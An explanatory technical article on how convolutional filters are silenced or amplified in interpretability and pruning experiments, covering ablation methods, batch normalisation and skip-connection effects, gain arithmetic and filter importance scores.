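# Ablating and amplifying the most important convolutional filters: what changes in a network's behaviour

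## Filters, feature maps and what an intervention tests

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns to recognise patterns, most often in images. Its basic part is the filter, a small block of learned numbers that slides across an image and gives a high value wherever the image matches it. A network that names the object in a photograph may contain thousands of filters. To find out what some of them contribute, researchers take a trained network and either ablate those filters, which means silencing their output, or amplify them, which means multiplying their output by a number greater than 1. They then measure how the network's answers change.

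The design was partly inspired by physiology. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that neurons in the early visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to edges and bars within small patches of the visual field. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, traces the line from that work to Kunihiko Fukushima's layered Neocognitron of 1980 and to the networks that Yann LeCun and collaborators trained to read handwritten ZIP codes in 1989. The breakthrough came in 2012, when a convolutional network beat its rivals on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), says such networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020. Transformers, an architecture that came from language processing, have since taken over much of the field, though convolutional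 networks remain in wide use.

### What a filter computes

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a 32 × 32 × 3 block of numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. In the Stanford lecture's example, a filter measures 5 × 5 × 3 and therefore holds 75 weights. At each position on the image, the network multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, then adds up the 75 products and one more learned number, the bias. The result is large when the patch under the filter resembles the pattern in the weights. The filter moves one pixel at a time through 28 positions across and 28 down (32 − 5 + 1), so the results fill a 28 × 28 grid, called the filter's feature map. This grid is also called an "activation map" or "channel", and papers on ablation often call it a "unit".

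Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* gives a smaller example of summing across channels. The input has two channels, and the filter has four weights for each. On the first channel, the patch holds 0, 1, 3 and 4 and the weights are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the products sum to 19. On the second, the patch holds 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the products sum to 37. The entry in the feature map is the total, 56, and each channel's contribution cannot be recovered from that number alone.

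Most networks then apply a rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A feature map can therefore be zero over much or all of an image. Ablating a filter whose map is already zero everywhere changes nothing for that image, which is one reason the effect of an ablation depends so much on the test images.

A layer contains many filters. Six filters of the size above produce six maps, and the stack (28 × 28 × 6) becomes the input to the next layer. Filters in that layer must be six deep, and ten 5 × 5 × 6 filters produce ten 24 × 24 maps. Each of these filters takes all six earlier maps as input, so a change to one map in the first layer reaches every filter in the second. Filters in the first layer often learn to detect edges at various angles and contrasts between colours, while deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures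 such as eyes or letters. In a classifier, the final layers turn the last maps into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

Dive into Deep Learning explains that training adjusts the channels to be useful jointly, so a weighted combination of several maps, rather than a single filter, may detect an edge. The book therefore warns against taking too literally the idea that each filter is one detector. If the network detects patterns this way, silencing one filter could partly damage several of them without destroying any.

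### Filter or kernel

The literature uses the word "kernel" inconsistently. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that when a layer receives several maps, one can describe the operation as a single three-dimensional kernel or as a separate two-dimensional kernel for each incoming map, with the results added together. The arithmetic is the same either way. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, call the three-dimensional object that generates one feature map a filter, and each two-dimensional slice inside it a kernel. *Towards Adaptive Deep Learning* (2025) follows the same usage. The textbook, however, calls the whole stack a kernel, so when Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, offer a method for "pruning convolutional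 kernels", the reader has to work out which object they mean.

Whether an experiment deletes a slice or a whole filter matters when comparing results. Deleting a slice removes one of a filter's inputs, but the filter still produces a map from the others. Deleting the filter removes its map, so the slice that each filter in the next layer applied to that map no longer has any effect. Here "filter" means the full set of weights that produces one feature map.

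### Batch normalisation and skip connections

Two later additions to the basic design affect what happens when someone interferes with a filter. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a step, usually placed between the convolution and the ReLU, that rescales each feature map:

y = γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

The step subtracts the map's mean, divides by its spread (ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. During training, the mean and variance are computed from the current small batch of images, over all positions in the map. After training they are constants, so the step multiplies each map by one fixed number and adds another. Subtracting the mean cancels the filter's own bias, so β acts as the bias instead.

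So a trained network already multiplies each filter's output by its own number, and changing a filter's strength alters a value that training had set. Batch normalisation also adds a number to each output, so a map of zeros going in generally doesn't come out as zeros. An experimenter who wants to silence a filter therefore has to consider whether to intervene before or after this step.

Skip connections came out of a puzzle about depth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain network of 34 layers made more errors on ImageNet than one of 18 layers, 28.54 per cent against 27.94, and the deeper network was worse even on its own training images. Their remedy was to add the input of a block of layers back to the block's output, map by map:

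y = F(x) + x

Here x is the block's input and F(x) is what its layers compute from it. The layers now only have to learn a correction to x. This change reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03 per cent and made networks of well over a hundred layers practical.

Ablating a filter at the end of a residual block removes the block's correction to one feature map, but the map's earlier content still arrives through the shortcut. A plain network has no such shortcut, so the same ablation may do much less damage in a residual network than in a plain one.

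### Observing a filter and intervening on it

If a filter in a late layer gives high values for photographs of dogs and low values for everything else, that doesn't show that the network uses it to recognise dogs. The layers after it might give its map almost no weight. Several other filters might carry the same information, so that the network would do just as well without this one. Or the filter might respond to grass, which lies under most of the dogs in the collection, while the network's classification depends on ears and muzzles detected by other filters.

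Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain the difference using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of questions. The question on the lowest rung is whether A correlates with B, and the question on the next is whether changing A changes B. A correlation does not establish that changing A would change B, because a common cause can produce it. For example, an earlier layer may feed both the dog filter and the dog answer by separate routes, without the filter influencing the answer.

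An intervention separates the two cases. The experimenter runs the same image through the same network twice, once with the network intact and once with the filter's output set to a chosen value. The other weights and everything earlier in the network stay the same, so if the answer changes, the change must have come through that filter.

Researchers who study the internals of networks now treat the distinction between observation and intervention as basic. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide the field's methods into those that only observe and those that modify components to study the effect. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe using pictures of activations to generate hypotheses and then testing them with interventions. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) applies the same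 distinction to models that reason in their internal activations, where a pattern may be visible but play no part in producing the answer.

In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) use the example of "cat neurons", which are active only for images of cats. Such a neuron is easy to interpret, but it may not be important to the network. They tested importance by deleting neurons, since performance should drop substantially if an important neuron is removed. This makes it possible to measure how closely a neuron's importance is related to how selective it is.

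By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, an intervention supports the claim that altering a component changed a behaviour under the conditions tested. It does not show that the component is the mechanism behind the behaviour, because a behaviour may depend on a component that does not produce it.

### The gain

Ablating and amplifying a filter can both be done by multiplying its feature map *a* by a gain α. A gain of 0 ablates the filter, and a gain of 1 leaves the network unchanged. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the filter, and values above 1 amplify it. Cirillo and colleagues describe related methods in image generators, where researchers multiply the activations behind an unwanted concept by a negative number, or strengthen and weaken neurons that correlate with a bias. Setting the feature map to zero is the most common form of ablation, but some experimenters replace it with the filter's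 average output instead.

Some arithmetic shows why it is worth both ablating and amplifying a filter. A filter in the next layer adds up contributions from all the maps it receives. At a given position, let *c* be the contribution from the filter under study and *r* the sum of everything else. The intact total is *r* + *c*. Applying a gain α makes it *r* + α*c*, a change of (α − 1)*c*. Ablation (α = 0) therefore subtracts *c* and doubling (α = 2) adds *c*, so at this stage the two changes are equal in size and opposite in sign.

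The ReLU breaks the symmetry. Let *c* be 3 and *r* be −4. The intact total is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Ablating the filter brings the total to −4, which also becomes 0, so the ablation has no effect at this position. Doubling the filter brings the total to 2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. A filter can therefore have no effect when researchers remove it but still change the network's behaviour when they amplify it. The reverse can happen when the next layer gives the map negative weights. Let *c* be −3 and *r* be 2. The intact total is again −1 and the output 0. Ablation raises the output to 2, while doubling brings the total to −4 and leaves the output at 0. Researchers therefore can't infer the effect of amplifying a filter from the effect of ablating it, or vice versa.

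### Lesions, pruning and the questions that follow

The idea of learning what a part does by destroying it comes from neuroscience. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) follows the model of lesion studies, in which experimenters damage neural tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer. One such study removed a class of neurons from the visual cortex of cats and revealed their role in the development of ocular dominance, the tendency of cortical cells to favour one eye. Morcos and Barrett note that researchers can delete a single artificial neuron with a precision that neuroscientists cannot match. The deletion is also reversible, because setting the gain back to 1 restores the network.

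Engineers also remove filters, but to make networks smaller and faster. This practice, called pruning, goes back at least to 1989, when LeCun and colleagues published Optimal Brain Damage, a method for deleting individual weights. Deleting scattered weights saves storage but not necessarily time. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, for example, the fully connected layers at the end hold 90 per cent of the parameters but account for less than 1 per cent of the computation, according to Li, Kadav and colleagues. Removing a whole filter from a convolutional layer does save time, because the network no longer has to compute the filter's feature map or process it in the next layer.

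People who prune a network look for filters they can remove with little effect, and they usually retrain the network afterwards to repair any damage. To understand how a network works, an experimenter instead removes the filters expected to matter most and studies the damage before any retraining. Both need to rank the filters, and many of the importance scores used to do so come from pruning research.

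Researchers can turn the gain of the filters ranked most important to 0, or well above 1. They can then measure whether accuracy falls across the board or the network loses one class and keeps the rest, what changes in the later layers that receive the altered maps, and how much of the damage further training can undo. They can also test the ranking itself, since an importance score is only a prediction of which filters the network needs. The test compares the harm from removing the top-ranked filters with the harm from removing the same number of filters chosen at random.

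## How a filter is silenced or rescaled

When an experimenter removes a filter, they have to choose values to fill its output map, because the next layer still takes that map as input. Zero is the usual choice. Alternatives include the filter's average output, its output for a different image, and the constant that does the least harm to the network's performance. The experimenter also has to choose where in the network to make the change. In a network with batch normalisation or skip connections, this choice can determine whether the filter is silenced at all.

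### Three ways to reach zero

The most direct method is to edit the filter's weights. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, silenced a filter by setting its weights and bias to 0. The bias must be 0 too, because a filter with zero weights and a bias of 0.3 would still produce a map full of 0.3s for every image.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, clamped the filter's activity instead of changing its weights. The filter computes its map as usual, and code then overwrites every entry with a fixed value before passing the map on. In a plain network without normalisation, the two edits give the same result when that value is 0, because the ReLU leaves 0 at 0. Clamping is more flexible, since the fixed value can be any number and there are no weights to restore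 afterwards.

Pruning deletes the filter. The smaller network produces exactly the same outputs as the original with that filter's map set to zero after the ReLU, because the next layer's weights for that map would only multiply zeros.

### Means and borrowed values

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that zero is arbitrary and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Suppose a filter's output stays between 4.9 and 5.1 whatever the image. That output carries almost no information about the image, but the later layers have learned to work with a steady input of about 5. Setting the output to zero removes that input, and the resulting damage would make an uninformative filter look important.

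Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the filter's output with its average over a set of images. A short formula shows what is gained. If a constant c replaces an output that varies from image to image, then

average squared error = variance + (mean − c)²

The error is smallest when c is the mean, where it equals the variance. Setting c to zero adds the square of the mean, which for the steady filter is 25, compared with a variance of less than 0.01.

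A mean-ablated filter can be deleted from the network if the biases in the next layer are adjusted to compensate. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves that fixing a unit's output at a constant c is equivalent to deleting the unit and adding c times its outgoing weight to the bias of each unit it feeds. If the mean is 5 and the outgoing weight is 0.2, the bias rises by 1.0. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) had already proposed removing units this way because it should change the loss less than setting their outputs to zero. For a convolutional filter, the amount added to each bias is c times the sum of the weights in the slice applied to that filter's map. The result is then the same as mean ablation except at the borders of the map, where part of the slice may lie over padding.

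An experimenter can compute one mean for the whole feature map or, as Morcos and colleagues did, a separate mean for each position. Separate means preserve the map's typical layout, so a filter that responds to sky keeps higher values near the top. They cannot be folded into the next layer's bias, because that bias is the same at every position.

Resample ablation replaces a filter's activation map with the one it produced for a different image. The values are realistic but describe the wrong image. If the network is processing a picture of a car and the replacement map comes from a photograph of a dog, the later layers receive evidence of a dog along with the other filters' evidence of a car.

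Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared several of these methods in transformers, including one that classifies ImageNet photographs. They also tried peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value. They propose that a neuron has a default output when nothing relevant is present, and that moving it away from this default adds noise as well as removing information. In the image classifier, they ablated a randomly chosen half of the neurons in the attention layers. Accuracy fell from 80.3 per cent to 48.7 with zeros, 48.7 with means and 47.7 with peak values. These three results differ too little to matter, because most of those neurons have outputs centred near zero and the methods therefore inserted nearly the same number. With values taken from images of random pixels, accuracy fell to 39.3 per cent.

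Papers do not always state clearly which value replaces a filter's output, and later descriptions of the same work can differ. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe Neuron Shapley, a method for ranking neurons by importance, as using zero ablation, while Li and Janson list it under mean ablation.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask how well a model could have done without a given component. They distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing adds false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model needed the component.

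Their remedy is to choose the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(model with the component set to a, intact model)

The loss here measures how far the ablated model's answers depart from the intact model's, rather than from the correct labels.

No replacement that ignores the current input can do less harm on average than a\*. Let G(a) be the average loss when the component is fixed at a, so that G is smallest at a\*. Resampling draws a at random, so its average loss is an average of values of G, which cannot be lower than the smallest value. Zero and the mean are particular choices of a, so their average loss cannot be lower either. Any harm they cause beyond the minimum must come from spoofing, since a\* conveys no more about the input than they do.

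The excess can be large. Li and Janson measured it in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences where the model has to supply the correct one of two names. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that from resampling and 33.0 per cent of that from mean ablation. So for a typical component here, about nine tenths of the apparent effect of zeroing came from using zero as the replacement value. These components were attention heads and blocks of fully connected layers, whose outputs do not pass through a ReLU, and the proportions could be quite different for convolutional filters.

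The drawback is cost, because a\* has no formula and the experimenter has to search for it separately for each component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts at the mean and adjusts the value by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss stops improving. Asiaee derives a cheaper approximation:

c\* = (Σ kᵢaᵢ − Σ sᵢ) / Σ kᵢ

Here aᵢ is the unit's output on image i, and sᵢ and kᵢ are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to that output. If the slopes are all zero and the curvatures are all equal, c\* is the mean of the aᵢ. Constants found for one unit at a time can still fail when an experimenter inserts many together, because each was chosen assuming the other units were intact. Asiaee had to refit them jointly to limit the damage.

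### When the mean does more damage than zero

Morcos and colleagues ablated more and more feature maps in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, once by setting the maps to zero and once by setting them to their means. Zeros did significantly less damage, even though the mean always gives a lower squared error than zero. They therefore used zeros in the rest of their experiments. They did not explain the result, but they warned that clamping a map to a value it rarely takes would probably hurt performance badly.

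That warning suggests an explanation, because the mean of a ReLU map can be such a value. Suppose a map is 0 at nine positions out of ten and 5 at the tenth. Its mean is 0.5, a value that never occurs. Replacing the map with zeros is exactly right at the nine positions, whereas replacing it with 0.5 is slightly wrong there, and both are badly wrong at the tenth. The mean still has the lower average squared error, 2.25 against 2.5, but it puts a faint trace of the pattern everywhere. When dozens of maps are replaced by their means, the next layer receives faint traces of dozens of patterns at once, whatever the photograph. Zeros resemble the maps for an image without those patterns, and the training data included many such images. In the terms Pochinkov and colleagues use, zero is the default value of a map like this.

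Results from other networks fit this account reasonably well, although none of them tests it directly. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, repeated the comparison in fully connected networks and could not reproduce the effect in general. It varied with the activation function, the layer, the order of ablation and the regularisation used to discourage overfitting. In ReLU networks trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen outputs to zero at each training step, zeros did less harm than means, by a wide margin in the second layer. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights instead of dropout, means sometimes did less harm. Li and Janson's discussion of dropout would predict the dropout result, since a network trained that way learns to treat zero as a sign that a unit carries no information.

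Replacing a unit's output with its mean can also beat setting it to zero by just as wide a margin. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) removed half the hidden neurons from the fully connected blocks of an image transformer with an intact accuracy of 81.73 per cent. Before any retraining, accuracy was 66.40 per cent when the neurons' means were folded into the next layer's bias and 26.04 per cent when they were not. But the paper deliberately removed the neurons whose output varied least. For these, as for the steady filter above, the mean is nearly exact and zero can be far off. The network also used a smooth activation function, which turns moderately negative inputs into small negative numbers, so zero was not the usual output of an inactive neuron.

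Setting a unit to zero has nearly the same effect as setting it to its mean activation when that mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods in seven language models. In the five models with mean activations close to zero, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the means often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

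In a convolutional network with ReLUs, zero is a sensible default replacement for a filter's activations as long as its map is already zero much of the time, which is easy to check. The mean is a better choice for a map that is active nearly everywhere.

### Before or after batch normalisation

An experimenter who tries to make a filter output zero by zeroing its weights can get a different constant if batch normalisation follows the convolution. Suppose the batch normalisation step has stored a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2 for the filter, with a learned scale γ of 1 and a learned shift β of 0.5. It turns a raw response x into (x + 1)/2 + 0.5. Setting the filter's weights to zero makes every raw response 0, which the step turns into (0 + 1)/2 + 0.5 = 1.0. The ReLU leaves this value unchanged, so the filter outputs 1.0 at every position for every image.

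The effect of amplification also depends on whether the edit comes before or after normalisation. A raw response of 3 normally becomes 2.5. Doubling it before normalisation gives (6 + 1)/2 + 0.5 = 4.0, while doubling the normalised response gives 5.0. The table shows how several edits change raw responses of 3 and −3. Without an edit, normalisation turns −3 into −0.5, which the ReLU then sets to 0.

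| Edit | Output after ReLU, raw response 3 | Output after ReLU, raw response −3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0 |
| Weights set to zero | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| γ set to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Map clamped to zero after normalisation | 0 | 0 |
| Raw response doubled | 4.0 | 0 |
| γ doubled | 4.5 | 0 |
| Map doubled after normalisation | 5.0 | 0 |

Setting the weights to zero switches the filter on at positions where it had been off. Setting γ to zero has a similar effect and leaves the constant β, as Li and Janson note in discussing pruning methods that push γ towards zero during training. In those methods β can adapt to the filter's absence as the filter fades, but in a network that has finished training, β suits the intact filter. β is the average of the map before the ReLU, so setting γ to zero is a form of mean ablation, though the experimenter may not intend it.

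These figures assume the network uses its stored mean and spread, as it should after training. In training mode, it recalculates both from the current batch, so doubling the raw responses also doubles the mean and the spread, and the change cancels. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes how multiplying a normalisation layer's input by any positive number leaves its output the same. A gain applied before a normalisation layer in training mode would therefore appear to have no effect.

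The safest place to ablate a filter is therefore after both the normalisation and the ReLU. A positive gain can be applied before or after the ReLU, because doubling a number and then setting negatives to zero gives the same result as doing these steps in the reverse order, but with a negative gain the order matters.

### Why a skip connection keeps a channel alive

Silencing the last filter in a residual block removes only the block's correction to one channel. In the standard design, the network normalises that filter's map, adds the shortcut and then applies the ReLU. Suppose that at some position the shortcut's value is 1.5 and the filter contributes −0.7, for a total of 0.8. Clamping the filter's normalised map to zero leaves 1.5, so the channel stays active and its value nearly doubles. Zeroing the filter's weights instead, with the normalisation constants from the example above, makes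 its contribution 1.0 and the total 2.5.

Silencing the channel itself requires clamping it to zero after the block's output is added to the shortcut. The channel then stays at zero only until the next block, where another filter adds its output to it. Keeping it at zero means clamping it after every block, which removes the contributions of several filters rather than one. Filters earlier in a block are easier to silence because no shortcut bypasses them individually, so their feature maps stay at zero once clamped.

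Physical deletion has the same problem. All the blocks in a stage share one set of channels, so deleting a channel means deleting it from all of them. In Asiaee's tests of ResNet-56, a 56-layer residual network trained on photographs in 100 classes, deleting a quarter of the channels throughout the last stage left an accuracy of 25.3 per cent without retraining. Removing a quarter only just before the classifier left 67.0 per cent. The two tests used different rankings, and the first also made the network smaller, so the shared channels don't account for the whole gap.

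### How removal and amplification are related

Removal and doubling are both values of the gain α, so one formula can describe them. Let L(α) be the average loss when an experimenter multiplies a filter's map by α. Let g be the slope of L at α = 1 and h its curvature there, that is, the first and second derivatives. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(α) − L(1) ≈ (α − 1)g + ½(α − 1)²h

Setting α to 0 and to 2 gives

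removal: L(0) − L(1) ≈ −g + ½h

doubling: L(2) − L(1) ≈ g + ½h

The slope g affects the loss in opposite directions when a filter is removed and when it is doubled, while the curvature h has the same effect in both cases, so g and h can be estimated from the two changes in loss. If removing a filter raises the loss by 0.05 and doubling it raises the loss by 0.03, adding the two gives h ≈ 0.08, and subtracting the first from the second and halving the result gives g ≈ −0.01. Asiaee uses the same kind of expansion for replacing a unit's output with any other value.

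Training has a particular consequence for g. Consider a filter with weights w and bias b, followed directly by a ReLU. Multiplying its map by α has the same effect as multiplying w and b by α, so by the chain rule

g = w · ∂L/∂w + b · ∂L/∂b

Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the loss. If it ends at a stationary point, where small changes to them no longer alter the loss to first order, both derivatives are zero and so is g. With batch normalisation the same argument applies to γ and β, since multiplying the normalised map by α is the same as multiplying both of them by α. What remains is

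L(α) − L(1) ≈ ½(α − 1)²h

At a minimum of the loss, h cannot be negative. Removing the filter and doubling it should then each raise the loss by about ½h, or not at all if the loss is flat in that direction. Training has already set the filter's strength, so a large change either way is likely to raise the loss. This gives no reason to expect that amplifying a filter will improve a well-trained network, which makes it a useful baseline for amplification experiments.

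The prediction relies on an expansion that is reliable only for small changes, but real experiments often make large ones. Removing or doubling a filter changes its output by its full size. At a gain of 10, the formula predicts 81 times the harm of doubling. The true loss cannot keep growing that fast in a ReLU network, because the class scores eventually change in proportion to α and the usual classification loss grows no faster than the scores.

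The ReLU also creates thresholds that the derivatives do not capture. In the earlier example, where the filter under study contributes 3 and everything else −4, the output is 0 in the intact network, becomes positive once α passes 4/3, and reaches 2 when the filter is doubled. A slight change from α = 1 leaves the output at 0, so both derivatives are zero at that position and the expansion predicts no effect at any gain.

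Regularisation shifts the slope. Many networks train with weight decay, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At a stationary point the slope of the original loss then has to balance the slope of the penalty. If the penalty covers the bias too, with b included in w, the result is

g = −λ‖w‖²

The slope g is negative, so making the filter slightly stronger would reduce the classification loss, and removing the filter should do more harm than doubling it. The effect is usually small. For example, if λ is 0.0001 and the squared weights sum to 2, g is −0.0002.

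The use of held-out images probably matters more. The slope is zero for the average loss on the training images, but it need not be zero on held-out images or for each class separately. Strengthening a filter slightly may reduce the loss on dogs and raise it on cats by the same amount, with no first-order change in the average. Training also usually stops before it reaches an exact stationary point. Doubling a filter can therefore help on a test set without contradicting the derivation, but it means that at least one of the derivation's conditions did not hold.

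### A change of scale with no effect

A gain of 2 changes what a network computes because the rest of the network stays the same. But a matching change in the next layer can cancel a gain. Multiplying a filter's weights and bias by a positive number s makes its map s times as large, because ReLU(sz) = s · ReLU(z). Dividing the next layer's weights for that map by s cancels the increase exactly. For example, a response of 3 with a next-layer weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2. With s = 10, the response is 30, the weight is 0.04, and the contribution is still 1.2.

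Oh and colleagues prove a version of this for whole layers, including convolutions and pooling. If you multiply the weights of layer 1 by c₁, those of layer 2 by c₂ and so on, and multiply each layer's bias by the product of the factors up to and including that layer, the final scores are multiplied by the product of all the factors. The order of the classes stays the same if that product is positive, and the network computes exactly the same function if it is 1. On CIFAR-10, rescaling a network by this rule did not change test accuracy, but rescaling the weights without the matching changes to the biases lowered it.

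So the size of a filter's output is meaningful only relative to the weights that receive it. Zero ablation, mean ablation and multiplication by a gain have the same effect on the network's answers in the original and rescaled versions. The slope g and curvature h also stay the same, because both describe relative changes in the filter's strength. Clamping a map to a fixed number such as 1, or adding noise of a fixed size, would give different results in two networks that compute the same function.

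Rescaling filters can change which ones are selected by the size of their weights or outputs, even when the network's behaviour stays the same. Asiaee tested this in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 by rescaling the 256 units before the classifier with random factors between 0.01 and 100, and adjusting the classifier's weights to compensate. The network's scores changed by less than 0.00001. Asiaee then used several methods to select the more important half of the units before and after the rescaling, and measured the overlap as the number of units in both selections divided by the number in either. Selecting by the variance of the output gave an overlap of 0.346, and selecting by magnitude gave 0.359, against 0.333 for random selection. Selecting by the variance multiplied by the squared size of the outgoing weights gave the same units both times.

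## Scores that rank filters by importance

The most direct importance score, called the oracle score, is the rise in loss when one filter is ablated and the rest are left intact. It is slow to compute for every filter, so most researchers use faster scores and judge them against the oracle. Some of these faster scores need only the filter's weights, while others also need its outputs on a set of images or the gradient of the loss.

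### The oracle score

Ding, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Approximated Oracle Filter Pruning for Destructive CNN Width Optimization*, write the oracle score of a filter F as a sum over a sample of training images:

oracle(F) = Σ (loss without F − loss with F)

Some papers record the fall in accuracy instead of the change in loss, and the two measures tend to agree. When Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) silenced random groups of filters in a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, in *Towards Optimal Filter Pruning with Balanced Performance and Pruning Speed*, the drop in accuracy was almost proportional to the change in loss.

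Scoring requires one pass through the sample for every filter. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional filters, so scoring them all on 10,000 images means running the network about 42 million times. Removing filters one at a time and re-scoring the rest after each removal takes far more passes, up to 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 for a single layer of 64 filters.

The score can be negative. Molchanov and colleagues (2016) computed it for every filter in a VGG-16 network that they had fine-tuned to recognise 200 species of bird, and found that removing some filters slightly lowered the training loss. Accuracy held up better when they pruned the filters with the smallest absolute change in loss than when they started with those whose removal lowered it. A filter whose removal noticeably lowers the loss still has a large influence on the network, and removing many such filters made it unstable. The choice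 between signed and absolute scores matters less for finding the most important filters, because the largest changes in this network were increases.

### Scores from the weights

The simplest score is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights:

L1(F) = Σ |w|

One score is the filter's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which can be computed without any images. A filter with weights 0.5, −0.25, 0 and 0.25 scores 1.0. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li and colleagues reason that filters with small weights tend to produce weak feature maps, which should matter less. On CIFAR-10, removing the filters with the smallest norms from a VGG-16 network worked better than removing the same number of random filters or those with the largest norms.

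Another score that needs no extra computation is |γ|, the absolute value of the scale that batch normalisation learns for each filter. Batch normalisation gives every map the same spread and then multiplies it by γ, so |γ| is the spread of the map just before the ReLU. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, added a penalty of λ Σ |γ| to the loss during training, which pushed many scales close to zero. They then removed the filters with the smallest scales and retrained the network. Small scales are less informative in a network trained without that penalty, since nothing has pushed the scales of dispensable filters towards zero. The score also leaves out the shift β and the weights that the next layer applies to the map.

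### Scores from the outputs

*Network Trimming* (2016) proposes counting how often a filter is silent:

share of zeros = zero entries in the filter's maps after the ReLU ÷ all entries in those maps

A high share of zeros in a filter's output marks the filter as unimportant, on the assumption that it contributes little to later layers. One forward pass per image gives the share for every filter, without labels. In VGG-16, 631 neurons were zero more than 90 per cent of the time. The score can underrate filters that detect something rare. A filter that responds only to one class in a thousand will output zero on nearly every image, but may still be necessary for recognising that class.

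Class selectivity does use the labels. Morcos and colleagues, who adapted it from neuroscience, first average each map over its positions and then compare the classes:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the filter's mean output for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean output over all the other classes. A filter that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. One that responds only to dogs scores 1, and one that responds equally to everything scores 0. The score describes what a filter responds to, and only ablation can show whether the network depends on its selective filters. *PCACE* (Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman, 2021) ranks filters by the strongest correlation it can find between a filter's map and a class's score, and this ranking also has to be tested by ablation.

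Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*, give each filter a separate score for each class. For every image of the class, they mark positions in the filter's map one by one, strongest first, and count how many they mark before the positions, joined by lines, enclose a hole. If the counts are similar from image to image, the filter responds to the class with a consistent spatial pattern. They measure this consistency with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of images with a given count. The score is the share of images in which a hole appears, divided by H.

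One test of the ranking used the 512 filters in VGG-16's last convolutional layer and photographs of hognose snakes. Removing the 17 top-ranked filters cut accuracy on the snakes from 58 per cent to 9 per cent. Removing filters from the bottom of the ranking instead raised accuracy to 92 per cent with 96 per cent of the filters gone. The drop is good evidence that the ranking found filters that matter for this class. The rise is harder to interpret, because every test image showed a hognose snake, and a damaged network that gave almost any image that label would also do well.

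### The Taylor score

The first-order Taylor score estimates the effect of removing a filter without removing it. Let a_m be the value at position m of the filter's map for one image, and ∂L/∂a_m the slope of that image's loss with respect to this value. If the loss followed a straight line, setting the whole map to zero would change it by −Σ a_m · ∂L/∂a_m. In the 2016 paper, Molchanov and colleagues divide this sum by the number of positions M, take its absolute value for each image, and average over the images:

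Taylor(F) = average over images of | (1/M) Σ a_m · ∂L/∂a_m |

The sum is also the derivative of the loss with respect to the gain α. Multiplying the map by α turns each a_m into αa_m, so by the chain rule

∂L/∂α = Σ a_m · ∂L/∂a_m at α = 1

If gᵢ is this slope for image i, the average of the gᵢ over the training images is the slope g from the expansion of L(α) in the previous section. A filter gets a high Taylor score if a slight change in its gain would noticeably alter the loss on individual images. The backpropagation used in training already computes these slopes, so one forward and one backward pass per image are enough to score every filter.

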